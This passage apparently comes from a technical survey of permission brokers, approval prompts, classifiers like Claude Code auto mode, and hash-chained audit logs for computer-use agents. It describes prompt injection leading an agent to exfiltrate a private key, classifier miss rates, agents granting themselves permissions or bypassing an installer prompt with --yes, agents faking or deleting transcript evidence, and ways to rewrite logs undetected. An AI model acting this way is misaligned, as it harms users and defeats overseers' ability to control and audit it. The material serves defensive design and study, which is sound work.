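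The check on earlier actions is meant to catch harmful combinations. If the agent reads a confidential document and then emails its contents to an outsider, the broker treats the email as a disclosure, which needs its own permission. In principle, this covers a tax number that the agent reads in one program and emails from another. But the test version follows confidential data only through labelled references returned by the reading operation. It doesn't track data in screenshots or the clipboard, which is a serious gap for an agent that gets most of its information from screenshots.

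Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or sending a message. The agent could produce each effect through any of five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes: the screen, the command line, an application's programming interface, a script and MCP. They ran 1,732 scenarios in each of two versions of the software, and all 3,464 runs ended as specified. The action went through in 960 runs, the protocol refused it in 2,312, and in the other 192 it went through after the agent switched routes and obtained a new ticket.

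Zhu and Wang also worked out how a simpler system would do with one policy for all interfaces but no checks on the route, the state or the history. It gave the right answer in 1,440 of the 1,732 scenarios, missing 96 switches between routes, 96 changes of state and 100 forbidden combinations. These misses show what each check contributes. But Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the rules, so the full system's perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its specification. They haven't published the code or the records of the runs, so the results are hard for others to check.

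The test also skips the hardest part of controlling a screen, which is working out what is at a given pair of coordinates. Its screen actions arrive as completed forms that already include the name of the button's handler. CSAgent's method might work out what is at the coordinates for applications whose source code is available.

Zhu and Wang say their guarantees cover only the declared routes, not a whole desktop. On an ordinary computer, the agent might find a second mail program or a menu command that nobody listed. They recommend leaving out a general-purpose shell unless it exposes only a fixed set of operations. If an agent has an ordinary terminal, the terminal would need a separate limit, such as a sandbox.

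### Separate accounts and desktops on Windows

Microsoft takes a less precise approach that doesn't depend on understanding clicks. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which each agent has its own Windows account and works in an agent workspace, a separate session with its own desktop. The user can keep working in the normal session, and the agent has only a limited view of that session. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that applications driven by Copilot Actions, the company's agent for operating a PC, also run under the agent's account, so Windows can distinguish their activity from the user's. As of December 2025, the feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

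The operating system can then apply ordinary file permissions to the agent. The agent may request read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The `.ssh` folder isn't among them, so the private key should be out of reach unless the user has made it available to other accounts. In newer preview builds, the user can set each agent's access to always allow, ask every time or never allow. This setting appears to cover all six folders together, so a user who moved `invoices` into Documents for the errand would also share any tax returns there. By default, the agent can use any application installed for all users.

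Browsers normally keep separate cookies for each account, so the agent doesn't start out logged in to the user's mail. It needs a login to send the bill through the mail site. Once it has one, the separate account doesn't stop it from emailing the stranger, because the Send button works the same way in either session.

Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations and still provides isolation. It also says it will defend the workspace's security boundaries, which suggests it would treat an escape as a vulnerability to fix. Microsoft has announced another form of policy-driven containment for agents on Windows 11, in *Microsoft Execution Containers*.

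Under Microsoft's principles for these features, agents also "must be able to produce logs outlining their activities", and Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log", one in which later changes can be detected. These are requirements for the design, not a description of the preview. The documentation explains the accounts, folders and consent settings in some detail, but not how Windows would build such a log or check an agent's entries against it.

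## Who decides what the agent may do

A rule can restrict the agent's mail to known suppliers, but somebody has to write the rule, and somebody or something still has to judge whether a particular supplier should get the tax number. The user can approve each action as it comes up or write a policy beforehand. A second model, called a classifier, can review actions in the user's place, or the agent can decide for itself.

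### The user at each step

The best reason to ask users is that they know what they meant. A user may remember that a supplier phoned last week to ask for the tax number, a fact unavailable to any rule or model. Other people can find it hard to tell what a request covers. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether the instructions in invented office tasks authorized 106 proposed changes, and they reached no clear majority on 28.

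But sorting the invoices may take hundreds of calls, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

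An experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a user with personal files on the disk. That might explain the low overall refusal rate, but it explains the decline less easily.

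Some users respond to the interruptions by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and prompts that showed a command but not its effect contributed to 31. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the agent instead of answering prompts. Watching works for a long sorting job but is too slow to stop an email from being sent.

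### A policy written beforehand

A policy can set what the agent may do before the agent has read anything a stranger wrote, and it applies to every call in the same way. But its author has to decide about cases that haven't come up yet, which people are often reluctant to do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that a model referred to them. A third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information, choosing "allow",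 "ask" or "never" for each.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on each action themselves and 54% for those helped by a model. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while the group that decided on every action approved 40%. Writing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but it didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent on setup. All three groups felt similarly in control.

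Yan's study can't show why the rule writers approved so much, and they had nothing real at stake. The broad categories were part of the problem, because a rule never to send information would also have blocked emails the tasks required. For the errand, a rule that allows email to the accountant and asks about everyone else would be more useful. But broad categories don't explain everything, because 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for access to private information, even though "never" would have blocked all the unrequested access and nothing the tasks needed.

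People also write rules that the software can't enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looked at security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files, which give Claude Code instructions in ordinary language. An automated estimate put the share that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce at 16.6%, and human checks suggested that this was too high. For example, permission patterns can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they don't inspect the contents of files.

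### A classifier

A classifier doesn't tire as a human reviewer can, and unlike a fixed rule, it can take the user's wording into account. The main example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which sessions normally start.

In the March version, shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier unless one of the user's narrower rules already allows them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for an action, and the tool results, where planted text would arrive. The classifier then works in two steps:

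1. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
2. If the quick answer is to block, it considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

Suppose the grey sentence leads the agent to email the private key to the stranger. The classifier gets a request about invoices and a call that sends a key to an address the user never mentioned, which should be enough to block the call. But the user never mentioned the accountant's address either, and without the tool results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that address in the contacts or made it up.

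Anthropic's tests show what the second step gains and costs:

| Test | Quick answer only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from staff use) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

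Later results are mostly better. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to attack the classifier, which missed 12% of those attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users choose their mode, though, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

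An independent test in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave a much worse result. It used 128 requests that left the target or the risk unclear, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The requests were deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. But the gap for file edits matters on the errand, because Anthropic justifies skipping them by saying that users can review the changes through version control, and a folder of scanned invoices usually has no version control.

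A classifier can also miss harm because a command's text doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated container without network access. Caper then gives a model a short report of the files changed, credentials read and connections attempted, and undoes the command if the model rejects it. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 62.7% of runs with auto mode's design and 6.9% with Caper. The classifier was another company's model, so this compares the designs rather than testing Anthropic's actual product. In a separate comparison, a model that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of harmless commands without the report and 1.0% with it.

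Auto mode asks the user to decide after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That may not help much. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

### The agent itself

The agent has the most information about the task, including every document it has read. Letting it decide also requires no interruptions or extra checks, and some models resist planted instructions well. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, and none succeeded in auto mode. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. These results depend on the attacks chosen. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack on auto mode that succeeded in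 most of a small number of runs.

An agent can also exceed its authority without any attack. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that recommended some add-ons six hours after a decision to stand down. The user replied "Continué", meaning "go on". The agent said it would install them "with your approval" and started in the same turn. When the installer prompted for confirmation, the agent reran it with the `--yes` option, which installed 107 add-ons.

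*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents respond to permission dialogs on Android. The researchers gave four models 67 tasks in five apps and inserted a dialog at the third step. It asked for a permission at one of four levels. For a task to set an alarm, these were:

1. Needed: notifications, so that the alarm can alert the user.
2. Convenient: location, to update the time zone.
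3. Irrelevant: contacts, to share alarms with friends.
4. Excessive risk: the microphone, to stop the alarm by voice.

Each model did every task at every level, for 1,072 trials in total. A good agent would grant the needed permissions and deny the others or leave them to the user. The table shows how often each model tapped "Allow". The last three columns combine the study's rates for individual apps, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

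| Model | Needed | Convenient | Irrelevant | Excessive risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 71% | 71% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% | 74% | 57% | 38% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74% | 39% | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 43% | 22% | 12% |

A controlled test changed only the name of the app making the request. During calendar tasks, the models granted 26 of 32 requests from Calendar and none of 32 from a music app called PiMusic. They seem to have relied on the familiar name instead of checking the request itself, although it makes sense to refuse an unrelated app. During music tasks, they granted 9 of 32 requests from Calendar, compared with 12 from PiMusic. In another test, Calendar asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists. The models agreed in 6 of 41 trials during music tasks and in 43 of 56 during calendar tasks, although the dialog was the same.

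Extra instructions reduced unnecessary grants, but often reduced needed ones too. A one-line reminder to check whether the task required the permission lowered Gemini's grant rate for the three unnecessary levels from 69.2% to 22.7%, while Gemini still granted 94% of needed permissions. The same reminder cut the share of needed permissions that GPT-5 granted from 67.6% to 34.9%. A step-by-step instruction brought unnecessary grants to 1.5% or less for every model, but needed grants fell to between 16.2% and 52.9%. Refusing a needed permission can make the task fail. For example, an agent that refuses notifications may set an alarm that never alerts the user.

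An agent that can tap buttons on a phone could widen its own authority by approving permission dialogs meant for the user. If it grants the Clock app microphone access this way, the app keeps that access after the task ends, and an agent that operates the app can use it too. The same could happen on a desktop if the harness shows its approval prompt in a window the agent can click. The approval has to happen somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the user's phone when the agent runs on a desktop.

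### Approving a batch in advance

Suppose the folder holds 40 invoices. If the user approves each move separately, they can take the latest file into account each time, and a mistaken approval affects only one invoice. But by the fortieth prompt, the user is probably not reading closely.

The agent could instead read all the invoices first, with no permission to change anything, and then propose a list of 40 moves. The user approves the list once, and the harness carries out only those moves. If two scans would end up with the same name, the user can notice this in the list. It would be harder to notice with separate prompts, which might be 20 approvals apart. But a single careless approval now covers 40 files, so the harness should also be able to undo the moves.

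Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown but only 3% of the permission requests. Some users may have rejected plans because they wanted a different approach to the task, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Approving a plan limits the agent only if software checks each later call against that plan. Call budgets and expiry times, like those in AgentCap's tokens, can help enforce the limits. An "always allow" button has no such limits, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it silently widens what the agent may do. An email should be left out of any batch approval, because the user can't take it back once it is sent.

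### What a prompt for the email should show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* also finds that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line. On the errand, that might be `python3 send.py`, which doesn't specify a recipient or a file. A more informative prompt could look like this:

```
SEND ONE EMAIL (cannot be undone)

From:        you@mail.example
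To:          office@accountant.example
             Source: "My accountant" in your contacts
Cc and Bcc:  none
Subject:     Brandt invoice, September
Message:     Please find the September bill attached.
Attachment:  invoices/Brandt/scan_014.pdf   [Open]
Your task:   "email the September bill from Brandt
             to my accountant"

This approval covers only this message and this file.

[Send]   [Edit]   [Don't send]
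```

The harness has to fill in these fields from the actual call and the attached file. If the model wrote the summary, planted text could make it describe an email to the stranger as one to the accountant. The harness should also record the attachment's hash when the user approves and check it before sending, in case another program replaces the file. When the supplier asks for the tax number, the prompt would show the number in the message and the supplier's address above it. The user could then decide whether that supplier has a reason to ask.

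People can make bad decisions even when prompts are clear. Yan described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and people who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of the unrequested ones. The harness can log the user's click, but the click doesn't prove the user read the prompt or meant to authorize the action.

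## How a hash chain reveals changes to a log

When the user clicks Send, the harness can log the approval, the email and the mail service's reply. Months later, somebody may use that log to find out which files the agent sent and which permission allowed it. If the log is an ordinary text file, any program running under the user's account could have changed it by then. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable because each entry's hash depends on that entry and every entry before it.

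### What an entry should hold

Suppose the user has given the agent overly broad grants, and the agent follows the grey sentence in the stranger's invoice. The log entry for reading the private key could look like this:

```json
{
  "seq": 3,
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:22Z",
  "agent": "invoice-sorter",
  "session": "s-51",
  "action": "read_file",
  "arguments": {"path": "~/.ssh/id_ed25519"},
  "decision": "allowed",
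  "grant": "read-home",
  "result": "411 bytes"
}
```

The sequence number gives the entry's place in the log, and the session separates this task from the agent's other work. The arguments help distinguish a suspicious call from legitimate ones that also use `read_file`. The grant reference identifies the permission that allowed the call, so the user can find `read-home` and narrow it. The log should also record refused calls, since a run of refusals may be the first sign that the agent is following planted text.

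*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a fuller entry with eight groups of fields. It records the call the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so a reader can see any difference. It also includes the approval prompt the user saw and hashes of the documents the agent consulted. On the errand, those hashes could help the user trace the theft to the stranger's PDF. The entry leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because its form varies between providers.

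*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The version from August 19, 2026 expires on February 19, 2027. Its intended status of "Standards Track" is Sharif's aim, not an IETF decision. The IETF's page for an earlier version, dated March 29, 2026, listed it as an individual draft with no publication stream and no responsible area director. The IETF's own work on the subject is at an early stage. Its *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* is a request for a session to discuss, among other things, a charter for such work.

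The draft covers most of what the errand's log needs, though it spreads the information over several records:

| What to record | Where it goes in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | No field. Each record gives the ID of the record before it. |
| Time | `timestamp` |
| Agent and session | `agent_id`, `agent_version` and `session_id` |
| Action and arguments | `action_type` and `action_detail`, with the tool's name and a hash of the arguments |
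| Permission decision | `outcome`, often in a separate decision record |
| Grant reference | An optional `policy_ref` in the decision record |
| Result | A separate record with a hash of the tool's response |

Every record must also state whether it was written before, during or after the action. If EU law classes the system as high-risk, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and another should follow afterward. Sharif added this because a log written only afterward provides no evidence that a permission check came first. On the errand, a record written beforehand would also help if the harness crashed while sending the email.

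### How each hash covers the earlier entries

The idea of linking records by hash comes from time-stamping. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a scheme to prevent a time-stamping service from backdating documents. Each certificate includes a hash that links it to the certificates before it, so the service can't insert a document between two old ones without contradicting certificates its customers already hold. Schneier and Kelsey (1999) later used hash chains to protect audit logs, and Bindschaedler and colleagues build on that work.

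Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls on a separate host and adds every decision to a chain. For entry $i$, it computes

$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \parallel i \parallel E(x_i))$

Here $x_i$ is the entry's content, $E$ is a fixed way to turn that content into bytes, and $\parallel$ joins the pieces end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, $h_0$. Each entry stores its own hash and the previous hash.

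For the errand, a short log might contain these four entries:

| Entry | Requested action | Grant | Result | Stored hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move `scan_014.pdf` to `Brandt` | `sort-invoices` | Moved | $h_0$, $h_1$ |
| 2 | Read `scan_022.pdf`, the stranger's invoice | `sort-invoices` | 2 pages | $h_1$, $h_2$ |
| 3 | Read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | `read-home` | 411 bytes | $h_2$, $h_3$ |
| 4 | Email the key to an outside address | `send-mail` | Sent | $h_3$, $h_4$ |

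To check the log, a verifier starts from $h_0$, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. It also checks that the sequence numbers have no gaps and that each entry's previous hash matches the hash of the entry before it. The verifier in aiAuthZ reports the first failure and whether it is a missing sequence number, a wrong previous hash or a changed entry.

If somebody changes the path in entry 3, the entry's recomputed hash no longer equals $h_3$. If they also replace $h_3$ with the new value, it no longer matches the link stored in entry 4. The last hash, $h_4$, depends on all four entries, so a copy of those 32 bytes is enough to check the content of the whole log.

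Entries in a hash chain must follow a single order, but a harness may run several tool calls at once. Agent Flight Recorder passes all calls through one writer and can mark those that ran at the same time, because their order in the log may only reflect when the writer received them. Sharif's draft gives each parallel path its own session and chain.

### Why the encoding must be unambiguous

The encoding $E$ has to produce the same bytes whenever it encodes the same entry. JSON, the text format in the example above, doesn't guarantee this. A database might return the fields in a different order or write `1.0` as `1`. The entry would mean the same thing, but its hash would change, and a log that nobody had tampered with would fail the check. Sharif's draft therefore requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes details such as field order and number format.

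Agent Flight Recorder uses a deterministic form of CBOR, a compact binary format that avoids JSON's problems with numbers and field order. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it also avoids the problem of variant Unicode spellings, but CBOR doesn't merge the two ways of storing a letter such as "é", so programs that handle the log must leave its text exactly as they received it.

Different entries must also produce different bytes. Suppose a log records a grant's call budget and its lifetime in seconds, and joins the two numbers without a separator. A budget of 1 with a lifetime of 160 and a budget of 11 with a lifetime of 60 both give `1160`, so somebody could change the record of a grant from one email to eleven without changing the hash. Field names, separators or stated lengths prevent this. In the formula for $h_i$, the previous hash is always 32 bytes, and the sequence number can have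 a fixed length too.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) relies on an unambiguous encoding to prove that its chain, which uses a secret key, reveals changes. The proof assumes that an altered entry gives the hash function an input that the honest writer never used. With an ambiguous encoding, an altered entry could produce the same input as an honest one.

Software that uses hashes for several purposes should also start each kind of input with its own label. Otherwise, a hash computed for one purpose might pass as valid for another. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses the same hash function for a robot's signed missions and its audit log, with a different label for each.

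### Seven ways to change the log

Suppose a malicious program on the user's machine now tries to hide the theft. In the table, "detected" means a verifier finds a problem. The last column assumes that, before the change, the user copied the number of entries (4) and the hash $h_4$ to a phone the program can't reach. A saved copy of a log's latest hash is called a checkpoint.

| Change | Chain alone | With the checkpoint |
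|---|---|---|
| **Edit:** replace the path in entry 3 with an invoice's path | Detected. The entry no longer matches $h_3$. | Detected |
| **Deletion:** remove entry 3 | Detected. The numbers skip from 2 to 4, and entry 4 still refers to $h_3$. | Detected |
| **Insertion:** add a fake user approval after entry 2 | Detected. The original entry 3 still has the number 3 and refers to $h_2$, not to the fake entry. | Detected |
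| **Swap:** exchange entries 2 and 3 | Detected. The numbers and links are out of order. | Detected |
| **Cut at the end:** remove entry 4 | Not detected. Entries 1 to 3 form a valid chain. | Detected. One entry is missing. |
| **Changed last entry:** make the accountant the recipient in entry 4 and update its hash | Not detected | Detected. The new hash differs from $h_4$. |
| **Full recomputation:** edit entry 3, then recompute all hashes and links from there on | Not detected | Detected. The last hash differs from $h_4$. |

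After the cut, the log shows that the agent read the key but not that it sent the key to anyone. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the log alone can't reveal whether entries were removed from its end. Sharif's draft recommends ending each session with a closing record, so a missing one might suggest that the log was cut. However, a crash can also prevent the closing record from being written, and a program that cuts the log can write a new one.

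A careless change to the last entry is easier to detect in some formats than in others. In aiAuthZ, each entry stores its own hash, so an edit fails the check unless the editor also updates that hash. In Sharif's format, each record stores only the previous record's hash, so somebody can change the last record without having to update any hash. The closing record also has a hash for the session, but that hash covers only the records before it.

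Nakrani (2026) tested AuditWeave, a library for logging AI-assisted work, with 500 trials each of edits, deletions, insertions and swaps. The verifier detected all 2,000 changes. Nakrani says this only confirms that the software works as designed, since detection follows from how the chain works. The deletions presumably never removed the last event, because the remaining events would still have formed a valid chain and passed verification.

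Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each kind of change at ten positions, including the end, in a log of 10,000 events. With the chain alone, the verifier caught every swap but only nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing the one at the final event each time. The 90% detection rate is misleading because someone who wants to hide the last action will always target the final event, where the check fails. In another test, a second recorder wrote a different continuation from a shared starting point, with correct hashes throughout. With the chain alone, the verifier detected none of the ten cases.

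Recomputing the whole chain requires no secret and takes little time. Nakrani's library takes about 39 microseconds to record each event in a log of 100,000, so a program working at that speed could rebuild the log in about four seconds. If the chain uses no secret key and only the writer has a copy, a verifier can detect careless or partial changes but not a rewrite with correctly recomputed hashes.

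Haber and Stornetta's customers had more protection against a rewrite because they held certificates that the service couldn't alter. A log in the user's home folder has no outside copies unless somebody makes them.

### How far a checkpoint reaches

A log can keep growing after the user saves a checkpoint. When it has 50 entries, the verifier can still recompute the first four hashes and compare the fourth with the saved $h_4$. The checkpoint doesn't cover later entries. If the user had saved $h_2$ and nothing later, the malicious program could have rewritten or removed the entries about the private key, and the log would still have passed the check.

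*CATP* (2026), which describes a system for authorizing and auditing local agents, tested whether removing entries from the end of a log could be detected. The log had 600 entries, with checkpoints at entries 200 and 400. The chain still passed the ordinary check when the log was cut to 550 entries and when it was cut to 350. The checkpoint at entry 400 exposed the cut to 350 because entry 400 was missing, but it couldn't expose the cut to 550, which removed only later entries.

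More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries exposed. The system in *Safety Does Not Compose* makes one after each iteration of the agent's loop, so only the latest iteration is unprotected. Its checkpoints include the number of entries as well as the hash, so the verifier can detect a shortened log by counting its entries.

A checkpoint saved beside the log adds little protection, because a program that rewrites the log can replace the checkpoint too. *BioFirewall*, which describes a system that screens AI agents' genetic designs for biosecurity risks, acknowledges this limit. The system's verifier can accept a hash and an entry count stored elsewhere, but in the current release, the same administrator controls both the log and the verifier. The paper claims only that the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without that control.

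A failed check may have an innocent cause. Sharif's draft lists crashes and damaged storage alongside deliberate tampering as causes of a broken chain. It tells software to mark the break as critical and preserve the damaged log, because the hashes can't restore the original entries.

### Deleting private content from a chained log

The errand's log may contain suppliers' bank details, messages to the accountant and the user's tax number. The user may later want to delete some of this, or a supplier may have a legal right to its erasure. If the chain hashes that text directly, deleting it makes verification fail, just as tampering would.

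The usual way to let a user delete private content without changing the chain's hashes is to put only a hash of the content, called a digest, in the chained entry and store the content elsewhere. While the content exists, anyone who has it can hash it and compare the result with the digest. After the user deletes the content, the digest stays in the entry, so the hashes that cover the entry don't change.

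Sharif's draft uses digests for arguments and results, but deleting a whole record means replacing it with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for the deletion. The replacement breaks the chain, because the next record still contains the hash of the original. The tombstone therefore also includes the original hash, and verifiers following the draft accept the break. The chain doesn't cover the tombstone's text, so a program that can edit the log could replace the record of the stolen key with a tombstone that gives data protection as the reason.

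Kodathala's aiAuthZ keeps the original entry and deletes only its private content, in a process he calls crypto-erasure:

1. When the gateway logs a decision, it encrypts the private content and stores it in separate columns of the same database row.
2. It computes the row's hash from the decision and digests of the content. The hash doesn't cover the encrypted data.
3. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted columns and marks the row as redacted.
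4. It adds an entry about the redaction to the end of the chain.

The chain still verifies because the data used to compute the row's hash hasn't changed. The new entry also records the redaction in the log, unlike a tombstone that somebody can add without leaving any other trace.

"Crypto-erasure" more often means destroying an encryption key, which makes every copy of the encrypted data unreadable, including copies in backups. Kodathala's procedure clears the data but doesn't destroy the gateway's master key, so anyone with that key and an old backup could still read the content.

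Destroying a key is harder if the software derived it from another key. Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from a key for a batch of events, and derives the batch key from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can compute the event's key again. Deleting the batch key likewise achieves nothing while the master secret exists. They do not claim that destroying keys satisfies data-protection law, because compliance depends partly on what the remaining information reveals.

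### Why short values need a random salt

Short content may be recoverable after redaction because its digest is still in the log, although Kodathala says the content is unrecoverable. Suppose the user's tax number has nine digits, and the log contains its plain SHA-256 hash. An attacker can hash the one billion possible numbers until one matches. Trying them all takes less than three hours at about 0.01 milliseconds per hash, the speed Sharif's draft gives for ordinary hardware. A graphics card is much faster. The same attack works on a message such as "Our tax number is" followed by nine digits, because the attacker can guess the wording.

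In the sample log in Sharif's draft, the hash of one input begins with `9f86d081884c7d659a`, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". The input is presumably a placeholder, but anyone who hashed a list of common words would find the match. The draft nevertheless claims that nobody can reverse the fingerprint it keeps of a record's full content. It also recommends keeping this fingerprint in the tombstone, where someone could use it to confirm a guess about content the user had erased.

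A salt, which is a random value hashed together with the content, prevents this kind of guessing. For private content $c$, the harness generates a random value $r$ of 32 bytes and puts this digest in the log:

$d = \mathrm{SHA256}(r \parallel E(c))$

Without $r$, an attacker who guesses the right tax number cannot confirm it. The harness stores $r$ with the private content, outside the chained entry, and deletes them together. If $r$ stayed in the log, the attacker could include it in each guess, and the search would take hardly any longer than before. As long as the content exists, the user can prove what it was by giving a verifier $c$ and $r$.

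Each value needs its own salt. If values shared a salt, two entries containing the same tax number would have the same digest, and revealing the salt to prove one value would expose the others to guessing. Separate salts and digests also let the user delete a tax number from a logged email but keep the email's subject line. Kodathala's description of aiAuthZ doesn't mention a salt, so someone may still be able to guess short or predictable content from its digest after redaction.

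A salt protects only the content that goes into the digest. If the entry for an email gives the supplier's address in plain text, the address stays in the log after the message is gone. The harness could record the address as a salted digest too, but once the user deletes the address, the log can no longer show who received the tax number.

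## Keeping the log's writer from rewriting it

A checkpoint on the user's phone covers the log only up to the moment of copying, and few people will copy a hash after every email. If the harness instead computes each entry's hash with HMAC, only someone with the secret key can recompute the chain after an edit. But the harness needs the key to write entries, and if it keeps the key in a file, the malicious program in the same account can read it, just as it could read a signing key. The program can then edit the entry about `id_ed25519` and compute valid hashes for everything after it.

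The agent may also tamper with its records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites the independent investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security evaluation. The investigators documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

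### Moving the log or its key out of reach

The simplest remedy is to run a small logging service under its own account. The service holds the key and appends whatever entries the harness sends, and the agent's account can't open the log file or the key. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that includes both separation of duties and protection of audit records against unauthorized change and deletion. On a personal machine, though, the user is usually also the administrator, and an agent that gets the administrator's password can read the service's files.

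*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a log whose keys stay outside the agent's workspace, and sketches a proof that an agent without them can't forge or reorder entries undetected. The paper adds that the proof doesn't cover anyone who holds the signing key. If a company runs the agent and keeps the key, its customers still have to trust the company not to alter the log.

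Remote storage gives stronger protection. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey say that a computer with a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine can simply send each log entry there as it creates it. A laptop often lacks such a connection, so its entries wait on the local disk, where an attacker can change them before they are sent. The remote service must also refuse deletions from the harness's own login, or an attacker who steals that login can erase the remote copy too. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that cryptography can only detect deletion, and that preventing it takes a medium nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

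A third place for the key is protected hardware. *EmLog* (2017) describes logging for small devices with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that runs code and stores secrets apart from the main operating system. A program with the user's rights can't copy the key out of this environment, but it may be able to impersonate the harness and get the hardware to record a false entry with a valid signature.

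### Erasing each key after use

Forward-secure logging is meant to protect existing log entries even if an attacker later gets the key. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for logs. In Bellare and Yee's scheme, the logging machine changes its key at the end of each time period and adds an entry recording the number of entries in that period. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme changes the key after every entry.

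In their scheme, the logging machine and a trusted machine first share a secret key, $A_1$. For the errand, the trusted machine could be the user's phone. Each entry $j$ gets the usual chain hash $h_j$ and a tag, and the laptop then derives the next key:

$t_j = \mathrm{HMAC}(A_j, h_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$

The log's writer erases $A_j$ as soon as it has $A_{j+1}$. Anyone with the current key can compute the next one, but computing the previous one would require reversing the hash. The phone still has $A_1$, so it can derive every later key and check every tag.

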